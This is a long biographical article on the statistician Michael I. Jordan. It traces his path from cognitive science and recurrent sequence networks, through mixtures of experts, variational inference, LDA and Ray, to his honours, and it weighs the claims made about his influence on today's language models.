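# Michael I. Jordan: a professional biography, from cognitive science to machine learning and the economics of AI

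## How did a psychology student come to work on neural networks?

Michael I. Jordan (born 1956) is an American researcher in statistics and machine learning, the field that builds programs by fitting their behavior to data instead of specifying it by hand. He is an emeritus professor at the University of California, Berkeley. According to the BBVA Foundation, he is also a senior researcher in Paris at Inria, France's national research institute for digital science and technology. His career matters to debates about AI because he helped build the field's methods and also criticizes the claims people make for them. In a 2018 essay, summarized in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), he asked colleagues to tone down the hype and develop AI as a human-centric engineering discipline.

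Jordan earned a bachelor's degree in psychology from Louisiana State University in 1978, a master's in mathematics (statistics) from Arizona State University in 1980, and a doctorate in cognitive science from the University of California, San Diego, in 1985, according to the biography on the WLA Prize site. Cognitive science combines psychology, computer science, linguistics, philosophy and neuroscience to study the mind.

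Jordan's own account of his career is less orderly than his degrees suggest. In the 2016 interview *The rise of data science has forced us to consider our relationship*, Alison Oliver, the editor of the website Statistics Views, asked him how he had come to statistics. He began with the three-volume autobiography of the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, which he thought was the first thing he read that set him on an intellectual career. In it he saw the first signs of the question that cognitive science would take up, how the mind works "as a computational entity running on biological hardware." Later in the interview he gave chance much of the credit, and guessed that if he lived his life again he would end up in a different discipline. Reading Russell explains his interest in the mind but not his work on neural networks, which owes more to where he studied.

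### Rumelhart and the PDP group

Jordan came to neural networks in San Diego, where David Rumelhart, a mathematical psychologist, taught from 1967 to 1987. Rumelhart had spent the early 1970s on symbolic models, which treat thinking as manipulating explicit symbols according to rules. He came to find these models unsatisfactory, according to the Golden Goose Award's profile, and from the middle of the decade he wrote papers on their shortcomings and looked for alternatives.

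He and James McClelland developed an alternative, parallel distributed processing (PDP), a 1980s program that modeled thought with networks of simple connected units. Each unit in such a neural network adds up its incoming signals, each weighted by its connection, and passes on a number that depends on the total. The network learns from examples by changing the weights. It is "distributed" because it represents each concept as a pattern of activity across many units, and the same units take part in many patterns. Plunkett (1988), in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, contrasted this approach with models in which a single unit stands for an entire concept. In a PDP network, similar concepts have overlapping patterns, so what the network learns about one partly carries over to the others.

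All this work was psychology, though engineers later took it up. Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine* notes that the National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research funded the early projects as attempts to model human cognitive abilities, and that one of the first results was a model of how people perceive letters and words. Rumelhart also believed that cognitive science needed formal theories to be a science, according to the Cognitive Science Society's *David E. Rumelhart Prize*. Jordan fitted in well because he had degrees in both psychology and mathematics.

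The group's most consequential product was back-propagation, a training method that Rumelhart published in 1986 with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. Earlier learning rules worked for networks whose inputs connect directly to their outputs, and such networks can compute only a limited class of functions. Adding "hidden" units in between removes the limit, but training the network then requires working out how much each hidden unit contributed to a mistake. Back-propagation does this by comparing the actual output with the desired one and passing the error backward through the connections. Each weight then changes in proportion to its effect on the total squared error. Jordan was using the algorithm in his own simulations by the time it appeared in print.

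Jordan has described Rumelhart's influence on him mostly as a way of approaching other people's fields. In emails to the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, which she quoted in NHPR's *Cognitive Science Honors Its Pioneers And Leaders*, he wrote that Rumelhart always found something useful in other traditions, while "lesser minds" made cartoon versions of neighboring disciplines to dismiss them. He also told Oliver that Rumelhart had been "a statistician at heart" and had helped him see cognition as statistical modeling. Jordan paid both tributes after winning the Rumelhart Prize, which may have encouraged generosity, but they are consistent with each other and with his later work.

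Some biographical listings give Donald Norman, a senior colleague of Rumelhart's at San Diego, as a second adviser, but the evidence for a formal role is thin. The catalogue record of the thesis, *The Learning of Representations for Sequential Performance* (1985), names no adviser. The Institute of Mathematical Statistics, in *Cognitive “Nobel” prize awarded to Michael Jordan*, mentions only Rumelhart as supervisor, and Jordan calls Rumelhart "my advisor and mentor." But in a technical report of May 1986, *Serial Order*, Jordan thanked both men "for their support of many years," naming Norman first, and he drew on Norman's research on slips of action and on typing. Norman clearly supported the work over a long period, but whether he formally co-supervised the thesis remains open.

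### How can a network produce actions in order?

Speaking, typing and tapping out a rhythm all require actions in a particular order, and people can perform the same actions in many orders. In his thesis, Jordan studied how a network might learn to do this, and he set out the resulting theory in two papers in 1986.

The oldest explanation of how people produce actions in order is that each action triggers the next. The psychologist Karl Lashley pointed out the flaw in 1951. In the sequence ABAC, A is followed once by B and once by C, so A alone can't determine which action comes next. Theorists who took the digital computer as their model instead proposed loading the actions into a list and stepping through it with a counter. That handles any order, but it suits speech badly because speech sounds overlap, an effect phoneticians call coarticulation. In a finding Jordan took from a 1974 study,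 French speakers saying *une sinistre structure* can start rounding their lips for the first vowel of *structure* six consonants early.

PDP networks seemed unlikely to offer a better answer. Critics complained that they showed no interesting sequential behavior, and this is true of the simplest kind, because a network without feedback computes a fixed function and so gives a constant output for a constant input. Jordan therefore used a recurrent network, which feeds some of its earlier activity back in as input.

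His design has four groups of units. The *plan* units hold a pattern that stays constant throughout a sequence and tells the network which sequence to produce. The pattern can be quite arbitrary, a label with no list of actions inside it. The *state* units represent where in the sequence the network has got to. Plan and state together drive the *hidden* units, and these drive the *output* units, whose activity is the current action. That action then feeds back into the state, and the cycle repeats. Everything turns on how the state changes from one step to the next. In the version that Jordan used for his reported simulations, each state unit follows the rule

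s(t) = μ·s(t−1) + y(t−1)

where y is the output, s is the state, and μ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the past fades.

Take a single output unit with μ = 0.5 and a starting state s(1) = 0, and let the network produce 1, then 0, then 1. The states that follow are:

- s(2) = 0.5 × 0 + 1 = 1
- s(3) = 0.5 × 1 + 0 = 0.5
- s(4) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 1 = 1.25

The network has produced a 1 twice, but the state is 1 after the first and 1.25 after the second. A chain cannot distinguish these two moments, but the network's hidden units receive different numbers and can respond with different next actions, which answers Lashley's objection.

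Jordan gave the example of a small network that produces the sequence AAAB, where A means both output units are on and B means both are off. With μ = 0.5, the value of each state unit rises from 0 to 1, 1.5 and then 1.75 after successive As. A single hidden unit switches on only at 1.75 and turns off both output units, producing the B. With a second hidden unit that has a lower threshold, and two plan units to select between the hidden units, the same network can produce either AB or AAAB.

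If the state stored only the last *n* outputs, it would fail whenever a stretch of length *n* occurred twice with different continuations. A fading trace has no fixed cutoff, but its memory is still limited in practice. At μ = 0.5, an output from ten steps back contributes only about 0.002 of its original value, and Jordan acknowledged that long repeated stretches would be hard to learn.

In the larger simulations, Jordan used back-propagation instead of setting the weights by hand. The network learned only the weights on the path from plan and state to output, while the feedback connections stayed fixed. Applying the algorithm to a recurrent network in full would have required every unit to keep a history of its past activity, which Jordan thought was unrealistic for a biological system. In one experiment, a network took 334 training trials to learn all six orderings of three actions, each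 with a random plan pattern. When Jordan fed the correct action back to the state units during training, instead of the network's own output, the number fell to 145 because the states no longer shifted as the network learned.

A network that had learned the sequence AAABA made an error in the third cycle when Jordan let it run in a loop, because leftover activity had built up in the state units. He had to train it on the transition from one cycle to the next before it would cycle properly.

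The same mechanism produces the overlap in speech. States close together in time are similar, and in these networks similar inputs give similar outputs, so each action affects its neighbors unless training prevents it. Jordan described each speech sound by eight features, such as voicing and lip-rounding, and left a feature unspecified where either value would do. Unspecified features generated no error, so training did not stop neighboring sounds from affecting them. The network began to round well before the rounded vowel when trained on *sinistre structure*, but showed no rounding when trained on *sinistre stricture*, where the vowel is unrounded.

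The match with the human data tells us something about speech, but less than it seems to. Jordan had chosen the unspecified features partly from known variation in pronunciation, so he had built in the permission to round early. The gradual build-up and its extent came from the network. He said explicitly that this was not a realistic model of speech production. The theory did make a testable prediction, that early rounding should be weaker when an unrounded sound follows the rounded vowel, but he knew of no evidence for or against it.

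By the time of his second 1986 paper, Jordan had become a postdoctoral researcher in a computer and information science department at the University of Massachusetts, a position he held until 1988. That paper, *Attractor dynamics and parallelism in a connectionist sequential machine*, gives more weight to the mathematics. Jordan had trained a network with two output units to visit the corners of a square repeatedly. When he started it from a point inside the square, its path spiraled outward until it followed the square, and when he started it from a point outside, its path moved inward. In dynamical systems, the learned sequence is called an *attractor*, a path to which nearby paths return, so a small disturbance does not ruin the performance. The physicist John Hopfield had shown in 1982 that networks can store memories as stable points, and Jordan's networks could store whole movements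 in a comparable way.

Researchers now call this design a Jordan network. The best-known variant comes from Elman (1990). As *Graded State Machines* explains, it feeds back the activity of its hidden units instead of its outputs, so its memory can hold information that never appears in the outputs.

### Two kinds of statistics

Jordan encountered statistics twice as a student, for unrelated reasons. The first was his subject matter. He told Oliver that a model of one person's thinking has to include what that person already expects, which made Bayesian inference the natural tool. Bayesian inference starts with stated prior probabilities for hypotheses and updates them as data arrive. Although priors that vary from person to person are a problem in most sciences, they are part of what a theory of an individual mind describes.

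The second reason was that cognitive scientists run experiments, and he had to analyze his data. His teachers taught him mostly frequentist statistics, in which one judges a method by how often it would go wrong if used repeatedly on new data. They taught him to seek objectivity, and he applied the same standard to the software he wrote, since other people would run it on many data sets.

His recollection of the Bayesian side needs some care. The 1986 network has no prior and no probabilities, so the same weights, plan and starting state give the same sequence every time. He also told Lombrozo that he cannot recall Rumelhart ever using the word "Bayesian." He may have had other student work in mind, or he may have been describing the 1980s in terms that became central for him later. His recollection of the frequentist side is easier to accept, because any experimental psychologist of the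 time would have had that training.

Jordan says that having good reasons for both approaches made him curious about how they fit together, which eventually drew him out of cognitive science and into statistics. He credits James Berger's textbook *Statistical Decision Theory* with finally bringing some clarity. He read two editions. Berger wrote the first as a frequentist and went over much of the same ground as a Bayesian in the second.

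## What did he contribute at MIT and Berkeley?

Jordan worked in MIT's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences from 1988 to 1998, rising from assistant to full professor. Part of his work there continued his research in San Diego, where he wrote his thesis on how a network could produce actions in the right order. He also studied human motor control, which is how the brain chooses the muscle commands that move a limb to its intended position. The WLA Prize biography lists "optimality principles for human motor control" among his contributions. Theories of this kind explain a movement as the best compromise between goals such as accuracy and low effort.

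His influence on machine learning came mostly from methods that work on any kind of data. He began working on two of them, mixtures of experts and variational inference, at MIT.

### Mixtures of experts

When one network has to learn several different tasks by back-propagation, the weight changes that help with one task often damage what it has learned about another. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), divided the work among several small networks, the *experts*. A further network, the *gate*, learns which experts suit which inputs. In its basic form the system handles each input in three steps:

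1. Every expert makes its own prediction.
2. The gate receives the same input and gives each expert a weight. The weights are positive and add up to 1.
3. The system averages the predictions using those weights.

If the gate gives two experts weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and they predict 10 and 20, the output is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12.

Now suppose the true value is 18. The obvious way to learn is to reduce the error of the average. But 12 is too low, so both experts would raise their predictions, including the second, whose 20 was already too high. Under this rule experts learn to cancel one another's errors, and many of them end up contributing to every case. Jacobs and colleagues instead compared each expert with the true value separately, and asked how likely it was that this expert was the right one for the case. If each expert's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4,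 the calculation goes as follows:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gate weight | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Prediction | 10 | 20 |
| Distance from 18, in standard deviations | 2 | 0.5 |
| Fit, exp(−distance²/2) | 0.135 | 0.882 |
| Weight × fit | 0.108 | 0.176 |
| Share of responsibility | 0.38 | 0.62 |

Each share in the last row is an expert's product divided by the total of the products, 0.285. This is Bayesian inference, where the gate weight is the prior probability that an expert is the right one and the share is the probability once the true value is known.

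Each expert's prediction moves toward 18 in proportion to the expert's share and error, so the second expert's prediction now comes down. For similar inputs, the gate shifts its weights from 0.8 and 0.2 toward 0.38 and 0.62. Over many examples, each expert specializes because it gets more of the cases it already predicts well.

In the first test, the mixtures learned faster than ordinary networks. Jacobs and colleagues trained them to tell apart four vowels from recordings of 50 speakers and tested them on another 25. The mixtures got 90% right, the same as ordinary networks of about the same size, but needed about 1,100 passes through the data, compared with 2,200 to 2,400. The trained mixtures used only two or three experts, even when they had eight.

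In *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm* (1993, published as a journal article in 1994), Jordan and Jacobs arranged the gates in a tree and changed how the system learns. Fitting the model would split into separate, fairly easy problems if it were known which expert had produced each data point. Because this is unknown, they used expectation-maximization (EM), an algorithm that statisticians had published in 1977. Each round of EM computes the shares of responsibility for each data point, then refits every expert and gate with those shares as weights. No round can make the data less probable under the model.

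They tried this on a problem from motor control, predicting how the four joints of a simulated robot arm accelerate under given forces. A tree with 16 experts converged in 35 passes, while a back-propagation network took 5,500. In its successful runs, the network was slightly more accurate, with a relative error of 0.09 against the tree's 0.10, but half of its runs never reached a reasonable error. The number of passes somewhat overstates EM's advantage, since EM does more computation in each one.

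Jordan shares the credit for all of this work. Robert Jacobs was first author of the 1991 paper, and according to a footnote in it, the idea came from a presentation that Jacobs and Geoffrey Hinton gave in 1988.

### Variational inference

Jordan told Oliver that Berkeley recruited him "to bridge between statistics and computer science." He joined both departments in 1998 and chaired Statistics from 2015 to 2017. In the same interview, he said the fields needed a bridge because the basic theory of statistics does not account for time limits, such as the tens of milliseconds a search engine may have to answer, and computer science had paid little attention to uncertainty.

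Variational inference belongs to both fields, because it deals with cases where the correct statistical answer takes too long to compute. *An Introduction to Variational Methods for Graphical Models* (Jordan, Ghahramani and colleagues, 1999) gives the example of a medical database with about 600 diseases and 4,000 symptoms. A doctor enters a patient's symptoms to get the probability of each disease. Because a symptom can have several possible causes, evidence for one disease weakens the case for another, so the program has to consider diseases in combination. In a set of standard test cases, the exact method typically had to handle a group of about 150 linked yes-or-no variables, which have about 10⁴⁵ combinations.

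Variational inference replaces the exact distribution with a simpler one, usually by ignoring some of the links between variables, and then looks for the simple distribution that comes closest. It rests on an identity:

log p(x) = lower bound + divergence

Here x is the data (the symptoms), and p(x) is its probability under the model. The divergence measures how far the simple distribution is from the exact one. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so the other term can never exceed log p(x).

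Nobody can calculate the divergence directly, since that would require the exact answer. But the lower bound can be computed, because it depends only on the simple distribution and on probabilities that the model already specifies. As long as the data and the model stay the same, log p(x) is fixed, so every increase in the bound reduces the divergence by the same amount and brings the approximation closer to the exact answer.

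A case with a single disease is small enough to check. Suppose the probability that a patient has the disease and shows the symptom is 0.03, and the probability that a patient shows the symptom without the disease is 0.01. Then the probability of the symptom, p(x), is 0.04, its natural logarithm is −3.22, and the exact probability of disease given the symptom is 0.03/0.04 = 0.75.

| Guessed probability of disease | Lower bound | Divergence | Sum |
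|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −3.36 | 0.14 | −3.22 |
| 0.70 | −3.23 | 0.01 | −3.22 |
| 0.75 | −3.22 | 0 | −3.22 |

The bound also helps when the model has unknown parameters. One can alternate between improving the approximation and adjusting the parameters, raising the bound each time. If the approximation can take any form, this is exactly the EM algorithm. With a restricted approximation, the guarantee is weaker because the lower bound on log p(x) rises but log p(x) itself may not.

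The quality of the answers depends on the choice of simple distribution, and Jordan and colleagues admitted that this choice was as much art as science. On four medical cases small enough to solve exactly, the method gave accurate values in under a second, while a leading random-sampling method needed much more computer time for similar accuracy.

The idea of replacing linked variables with independent ones came from statistical physics, and other researchers had applied it to neural networks by 1987. Hinton and Drew van Camp proposed a variational algorithm for neural networks in 1993. Jordan and his collaborators extended the approach to a wide range of statistical models and presented it in the 1999 tutorial in a form others could use.

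### Finding topics in documents

The best-known application is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a statistical model that finds recurring topics in a collection of documents. In *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (2003), Blei, Ng and Jordan defined a topic as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. The model treats each document as if it came from a random procedure that first draws a mix of topics, perhaps 70% arts and 30% budgets. For each word, the procedure then draws a topic from that mix and a word from that topic's probabilities.

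Nobody writes this way, but the procedure is useful in reverse, for inferring from the words alone which topics and mixes probably produced them. The exact calculation is again intractable, so Blei and colleagues used a simpler distribution that treats the topic mix and the topic of each word as independent, and raised the lower bound step by step.

They fitted a model with 100 topics to 16,000 Associated Press articles. The most probable words in one topic included "film," "music" and "theater," and in another "tax," "budget" and "billion." The researchers labeled these topics "Arts" and "Budgets" themselves. When they gave the model a new article about the Hearst Foundation's gifts to arts organizations in New York, the model drew mainly on four topics. One weakness of LDA is that it ignores word order, so it assigned the words of the name "William Randolph Hearst Foundation" to several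 topics.

LDA improved on a 1999 model by Thomas Hofmann, which also represented each document as a mix of topics. Hofmann's model learned a separate mix for each training document, so its number of parameters grew with the collection, and it had no natural way to handle new documents. LDA treats each mix as a random draw from a shared distribution, which also applies to new documents. In experiments on scientific abstracts and news articles, LDA consistently predicted unseen documents better than Hofmann's model and two simpler ones.

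Jonathan Pritchard, Matthew Stephens and Peter Donnelly had already proposed the same model for population genetics in 2000, and the 2003 work was an independent rediscovery, according to Wikipedia's *Latent Dirichlet allocation*.

### The 2001 resignations

The LDA paper appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, a free online journal that Jordan had helped to establish. Leslie Kaelbling, a computer scientist at MIT, founded it in 2000 as an alternative to *Machine Learning*, the field's leading journal, published by the Dutch company Kluwer. Jordan was one of the new journal's first editors while still on the board of *Machine Learning*.

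In *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR*, Jordan (2001) announced in October that he and 39 others had resigned from the board of *Machine Learning*. They objected to the subscription price of $1,050 a year for institutions and $120 for individuals, pointing out that authors received none of this money and that the fees kept potential readers away. The signatories included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and all three of Jordan's coauthors on the 1999 tutorial.

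Genome Biology (2001) called Jordan the instigator of the letter. JMLR's own history gives him the narrower role of coordinating the joint announcement after individual editors had begun to resign in July. Both accounts credit Kaelbling with founding JMLR.

Some who stayed had doubts about the new journal. Robert Holte, the editor of *Machine Learning*, told the *Boston Globe* that it had famous editors but no track record, which matters to promotion committees. Shai Ben-David, a board member who did not resign, worried that a journal with no page limit would be tempted to accept weak papers. Holte's concern faded quickly, because by 2002 JMLR ranked first among 74 journals in a standard citation index for artificial intelligence. Kluwer also began letting authors post their articles on their own web pages.

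### Students and teaching

By 2022 Jordan had mentored over 80 doctoral students and over 60 postdoctoral researchers, according to the WLA Prize biography. David Blei and Andrew Ng were his doctoral students at Berkeley. Blei became a leading researcher on topic models and later a joint editor-in-chief of JMLR. Ng later taught at Stanford and co-founded Google's deep learning group. Bengio, who worked with Jordan as a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, became one of the founders of modern deep learning. Although their later achievements are their own, they make Jordan's influence hard to measure by his papers alone.

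He and Ani Adhikari also started a first-year course at Berkeley that teaches programming and statistics together. Students write short programs that shuffle real data to test whether a pattern, such as a difference between the makeup of a county's juries and that of its population, could be due to chance. In an interview for BigDATAwire's *People to Watch 2018*, he said that over 2,000 students took the course each year.

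### Ray

Ray is a software system that spreads a program's work over many computers. Moritz, Nishihara and colleagues (2017) designed it for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Such a program has to simulate the results of its actions, train on them and choose new actions in one loop. Some simulations take milliseconds and others take hours. Many data systems of the time worked in rounds, so machines that finished early had to wait for the slowest one.

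Ray lets a program send a function to another machine and continue without waiting for the result. It supports both *tasks*, which keep no memory between calls, and *actors*, which keep the memory needed for work such as training a model. In the researchers' experiments, it ran more than 1.8 million tasks per second. Jordan was one of eleven authors on the paper, with Philipp Moritz and Robert Nishihara listed first.

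### Does his work underlie today's language models?

In explaining its award to Jordan, the BBVA Foundation links two of his contributions to ChatGPT. It calls variational inference a "core component" of such systems and Ray "the basis for ChatGPT." It does not mention his work on mixtures of experts, which has the clearest connection to current language models.

Many of these models now contain experts and gates. The model in the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) has one expert that is always active and 128 others, from which a gate selects 8 for each token (a word or part of a word). It uses only 12 billion of its 102.6 billion parameters on any one token. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (Pavlichenko, 2026) describes a smaller model with 12 billion parameters and 64 experts, 8 of them active. It needs about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 2.5 billion parameters.

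These savings come from a later idea, a gate that picks a few experts and skips the rest. In the 1991 system, every expert had to make a prediction during training, because the shares of responsibility depend on all of them. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) calls the older design *dense* gating and the newer one *sparse* gating. For the sparse design, the Solar Open report cites 2017 work by Noam Shazeer and colleagues. The experts are also now parts of the layers inside one large network, and they usually learn by back-propagation, without the EM algorithm of 1994.

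The basic arrangement is the part of Jordan's work that survives, with a gate that learns to divide inputs among experts while the experts also learn. Researchers still cite the work that introduced it. *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (2026) cites both the 1991 and the 1994 papers, and *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) cites the 1994 paper and a 1995 analysis by Jordan and Lei Xu of how the 1994 algorithm converges.

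Ray has a practical connection to language models. After a model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program scores them, and the scores guide the next update. Ray was built for this kind of mixed workload, and *RL in the Wild* (2025), a study of such training for deployed language models, cites the Ray paper. But "basis" is too strong a word for Ray's role, because Ray coordinates the computers on which a model trains or runs, and Moritz and colleagues stated that they did not intend it for building neural networks from scratch.

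The claim about variational inference is the weakest of the three. In its main training, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens before it. The log probability of a whole text is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens:

log p(text) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2, given token 1) + …

An ordinary language model has no hidden topics or diseases to sum over, so the computer can calculate every term in log p(text), and developers can raise it directly without using a lower bound. Variational inference matters more for other generative systems, such as variational autoencoders, which have hidden variables and train on a bound of this kind. LDA works with text but ignores word order, and Blei and colleagues noted in 2003 that they were not attempting to model language, so it is not an early version of ChatGPT.

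## Which honors has he received, and what were they for?

Psychologists, computer scientists, statisticians and mathematicians have all honored Jordan, usually for different parts of his work. The main honors are:

| Field | Honor | Given by | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academies | Member | National Academy of Sciences | 2010 |
| Academies | Member | National Academy of Engineering | 2010 |
| Academies | Member | American Academy of Arts and Sciences | 2011 |
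| Academies | Foreign member | Royal Society | 2021 |
| Academies | Foreign member | Chinese Academy of Sciences | 2025 |
| Cognitive science | Rumelhart Prize | Cognitive Science Society | 2015 |
| Computing and AI | Allen Newell Award | ACM and AAAI | 2009 |
| Computing and AI | Award for Research Excellence | IJCAI | 2016 |
| Computing and AI | John von Neumann Medal | IEEE | 2020 |
| Statistics | Neyman Lecture | Institute of Mathematical Statistics | 2011 |
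| Mathematics | Grenander Prize | American Mathematical Society | 2021 |
| International | WLA Prize | World Laureates Association | 2022 |
| International | Frontiers of Knowledge Award | BBVA Foundation | 2024 edition |

### Academies

The US National Academy of Sciences and National Academy of Engineering both elected Jordan in 2010. The engineering academy cited his contributions to the foundations and applications of machine learning. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected him in 2011 under computer sciences. Its profile, *Michael I. Jordan*, also credits him with contributions to cognitive science, computational biology, electrical engineering and statistics.

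Britain's Royal Society made him a foreign member in 2021 and lists him under seven subject groups, from engineering to molecular biology. It lists economics among his specialties because he had begun to study matching markets, where each side has preferences about the other, as workers and employers do. Most recently, the Chinese Academy of Sciences elected him as one of 27 foreign members in 2025, according to the Institute of Mathematical Statistics' *Michael I. Jordan elected to Chinese Academy of Sciences* (2025).

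Academies elect members for the work of a whole career and explain each choice in a line or two. Jordan's prizes show more about which of his ideas mattered, and to whom.

### The Rumelhart Prize

Jordan won the 2015 David E. Rumelhart Prize, which the Cognitive Science Society gives each year for a contribution to "the theoretical foundations of human cognition." The society announced his award in July 2014, at its annual meeting in Quebec City. The prize comes with $100,000 and a bronze medal. Robert Glushko, who like Jordan had been a student of Rumelhart's, established the prize in 2001, and his foundation funds it.

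Jordan was a less obvious choice than his training suggests, because by then he had spent 16 years in departments of statistics and computer science. The IMS notice of the prize credits him with influential models of learning, inference and control "in both biological and machine systems." In an NPR blog post republished by NHPR, Lombrozo highlighted his work on Bayesian nonparametrics, a family of statistical models that can grow as more data arrive.

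Many statistical models require the researcher to fix the number of categories in advance. A nonparametric model instead leaves some probability for a new category. Suppose such a model has sorted nine objects into a group of six and a group of three. In a common version, before its features are considered, the tenth object has a probability of 0.6 of joining the larger group, 0.3 of joining the smaller one and 0.1 of starting a new group. The probability of starting a new group falls as more objects are sorted, but it never reaches zero.

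Jordan told Lombrozo that this should interest psychologists because anyone who uses a statistical model as a model of thought must eventually ask what happens when data go beyond the model. People learn new categories, so a theory of the mind needs some answer. These models are therefore useful candidates for such a theory, though that doesn't show that people learn this way.

### Computing and AI

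His first major prize in computing was the 2009 Allen Newell Award. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) give it for breadth within computer science or for connecting computer science with other disciplines.

The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the field's oldest conferences, gave Jordan its Award for Research Excellence in 2016 for his research on the theory and application of statistical machine learning. According to IJCAI's *25th International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the award is for "a program of research of consistently high quality yielding several substantial results." The first winner, in 1985, was John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence." Later winners included Marvin Minsky, Judea Pearl and Geoffrey Hinton.

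The engineering organization IEEE awarded Jordan its John von Neumann Medal in 2020 "for contributions to machine learning and data science." According to the awards booklet from IEEE (2020), he helped turn unsupervised learning, in which a program finds structure in unlabeled data, from a collection of unrelated algorithms into a coherent field. The booklet's two main examples are the topic model LDA and variational inference.

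This is a fair description of what Jordan did with variational inference, since others had used the idea before he and his collaborators extended and organized it. The booklet is less fair about LDA, which it calls "his pioneering work" without mentioning his coauthors, David Blei and Andrew Ng. Medals for individuals encourage this kind of wording. The booklet is more careful than the BBVA Foundation about today's systems, giving variational methods "an important role" in deep learning without connecting them with any particular product.

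### Statistics and mathematics

The Institute of Mathematical Statistics has invited Jordan to give three of its named lectures: a Medallion Lecture in 2004, the Neyman Lecture in 2011 and the first Grace Wahba Lecture in 2022. The Neyman Lecture is named for Jerzy Neyman, a founder of modern statistics who began the statistics tradition at Berkeley that Jordan later joined.

In 2021 the American Mathematical Society gave him the Ulf Grenander Prize, which rewards important work on probabilistic models, statistical inference and related algorithms (American Mathematical Society, *Ulf Grenander Prize in Stochastic Theory and Modeling*, 2026). The citation, which the Institute of Mathematical Statistics reprinted, lists unsupervised learning, probabilistic computation and "core theory for balancing statistical fidelity with computation."

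Averaging 10,000 independent measurements instead of 100 takes a hundred times as many additions but makes the typical error only ten times smaller, so someone with a deadline may reasonably prefer the rougher answer. The trade-off between computation and accuracy is much harder to work out for complicated models.

In 2018 Jordan gave a plenary lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, which meets every four years. Mathematicians have also taken an interest in his work on optimization, the search for settings that make a quantity such as a model's error as small as possible. The standard method takes many small steps downhill. Accelerated methods reach the bottom sooner by carrying over some momentum from earlier steps, but it was hard to see why they worked so well. Jordan and his students treated the separate steps as an approximation to a smooth path, which they could study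 with the mathematics of moving bodies. When Oliver asked him in 2016 which publication made him proudest, he chose a paper on this subject with Andre Wibisono and Ashia Wilson, explaining that he was always proudest of his latest one.

When Oliver asked whether any of his honors had been a highlight, Jordan named the Neyman Lecture and the Rumelhart Prize. He had gone to Berkeley "to drink of the tradition" that Neyman started. He thought of himself as an applied statistician with a computational side, so he welcomed the chance to present his view of where applied statistics was going. The Rumelhart Prize came from the discipline he had started in and was named after the adviser who did much to shape his thinking.

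He chose no award from computing, although IJCAI had honored him that same summer. The setting may have influenced his choices, since he was speaking to a statistics website at a statistics conference. But it does not explain why he chose the Rumelhart Prize, and both choices have to do with people and traditions he felt he belonged to.

### Two international prizes

In September 2022 Jordan became the first winner of the World Laureates Association (WLA) Prize in Computer Science or Mathematics, worth 10 million yuan. The association, a nonprofit organization of prize-winning scientists, honored him for his contributions to the foundations of machine learning and its application.

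Its publicity went much further. According to the WLA Prize's *Michael I. Jordan* (2022), a translation of a Chinese report, the "underlying logic" of email, search engines, face recognition and online shopping comes from theories that Jordan laid down. No single researcher laid the foundations for all of these technologies. The BBVA Foundation, which later honored Jordan together with the computer scientist Anil Jain of Michigan State University, gave Jain much of the credit for face recognition.

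That prize was the Frontiers of Knowledge Award in Information and Communication Technologies, from the foundation of the Spanish bank BBVA. Biographies may date this same award to either 2024 or 2025, because it belongs to the 17th edition, for 2024, but the foundation announced it on 21 January 2025. The Institute of Mathematical Statistics published *Michael Jordan awarded BBVA Foundation Frontiers of Knowledge Award* (2025) in April, and Jordan gave his acceptance speech on 19 June.

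Jain and Jordan shared the prize for separate work. Jain developed methods for recognizing people by their fingerprints and faces. Jordan, in the committee's words, "provided unified algorithms for statistical and probabilistic inference." The BBVA Foundation's *Anil Jain y Michael I. Jordan, XVII Premio Fronteras del Conocimiento* (2025), which quotes the committee, also makes stronger claims about ChatGPT, but those are the foundation's own and not part of the committee's quoted reasons.

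The foundation received 41 nominations that year. The people who nominated the two winners included Yoshua Bengio and Blei, who had both trained with Jordan, and Guido Imbens, who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences. Former students often support nominations, and a separate committee made the decision, but some of the nominators knew Jordan's work closely and had a personal reason to value it.

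In his *Acceptance speech*, Jordan (2025) said little about the work that had won him the prize. He recalled that he had never planned to work in machine learning and had come to his problems "idiosyncratically," through psychology, neuroscience and statistics. He spent most of the rest of the speech on what he thought the field should do next.

### The 2016 influence ranking

Jordan's most repeated distinction is his first place in a new ranking of computer scientists by influence, which the journal *Science* reported on in April 2016. Schrepel still used it to introduce him in November 2026, telling listeners of the podcast episode *Michael I. Jordan on AI’s Knowledge Problem* that *Science* had called him the most influential computer scientist in the world.

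*Science* reported the ranking, which came from Semantic Scholar, a free academic search engine that the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had launched the previous November. Jordan led the list of 50 names, which was based on an automated analysis of published papers rather than a vote or a panel of judges.

Ordinary citation counts give a passing mention the same weight as a work that a whole paper builds on. Semantic Scholar tried to distinguish the two. As Communications of the ACM explained, its new measures included an author's recent citation rate, excluding self-citations, and the number of citations that a machine-learning program judged influential. EdTech Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Spotlights Academia’s Dominant Player* (2016) gave Jordan's figures: 87,266 total citations, an average of 9,420 a year over the previous three years, and 1,294 "highly influential"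 citations. The highly influential citations are about 1.5% of his total, so their number depends heavily on how the program selected them.

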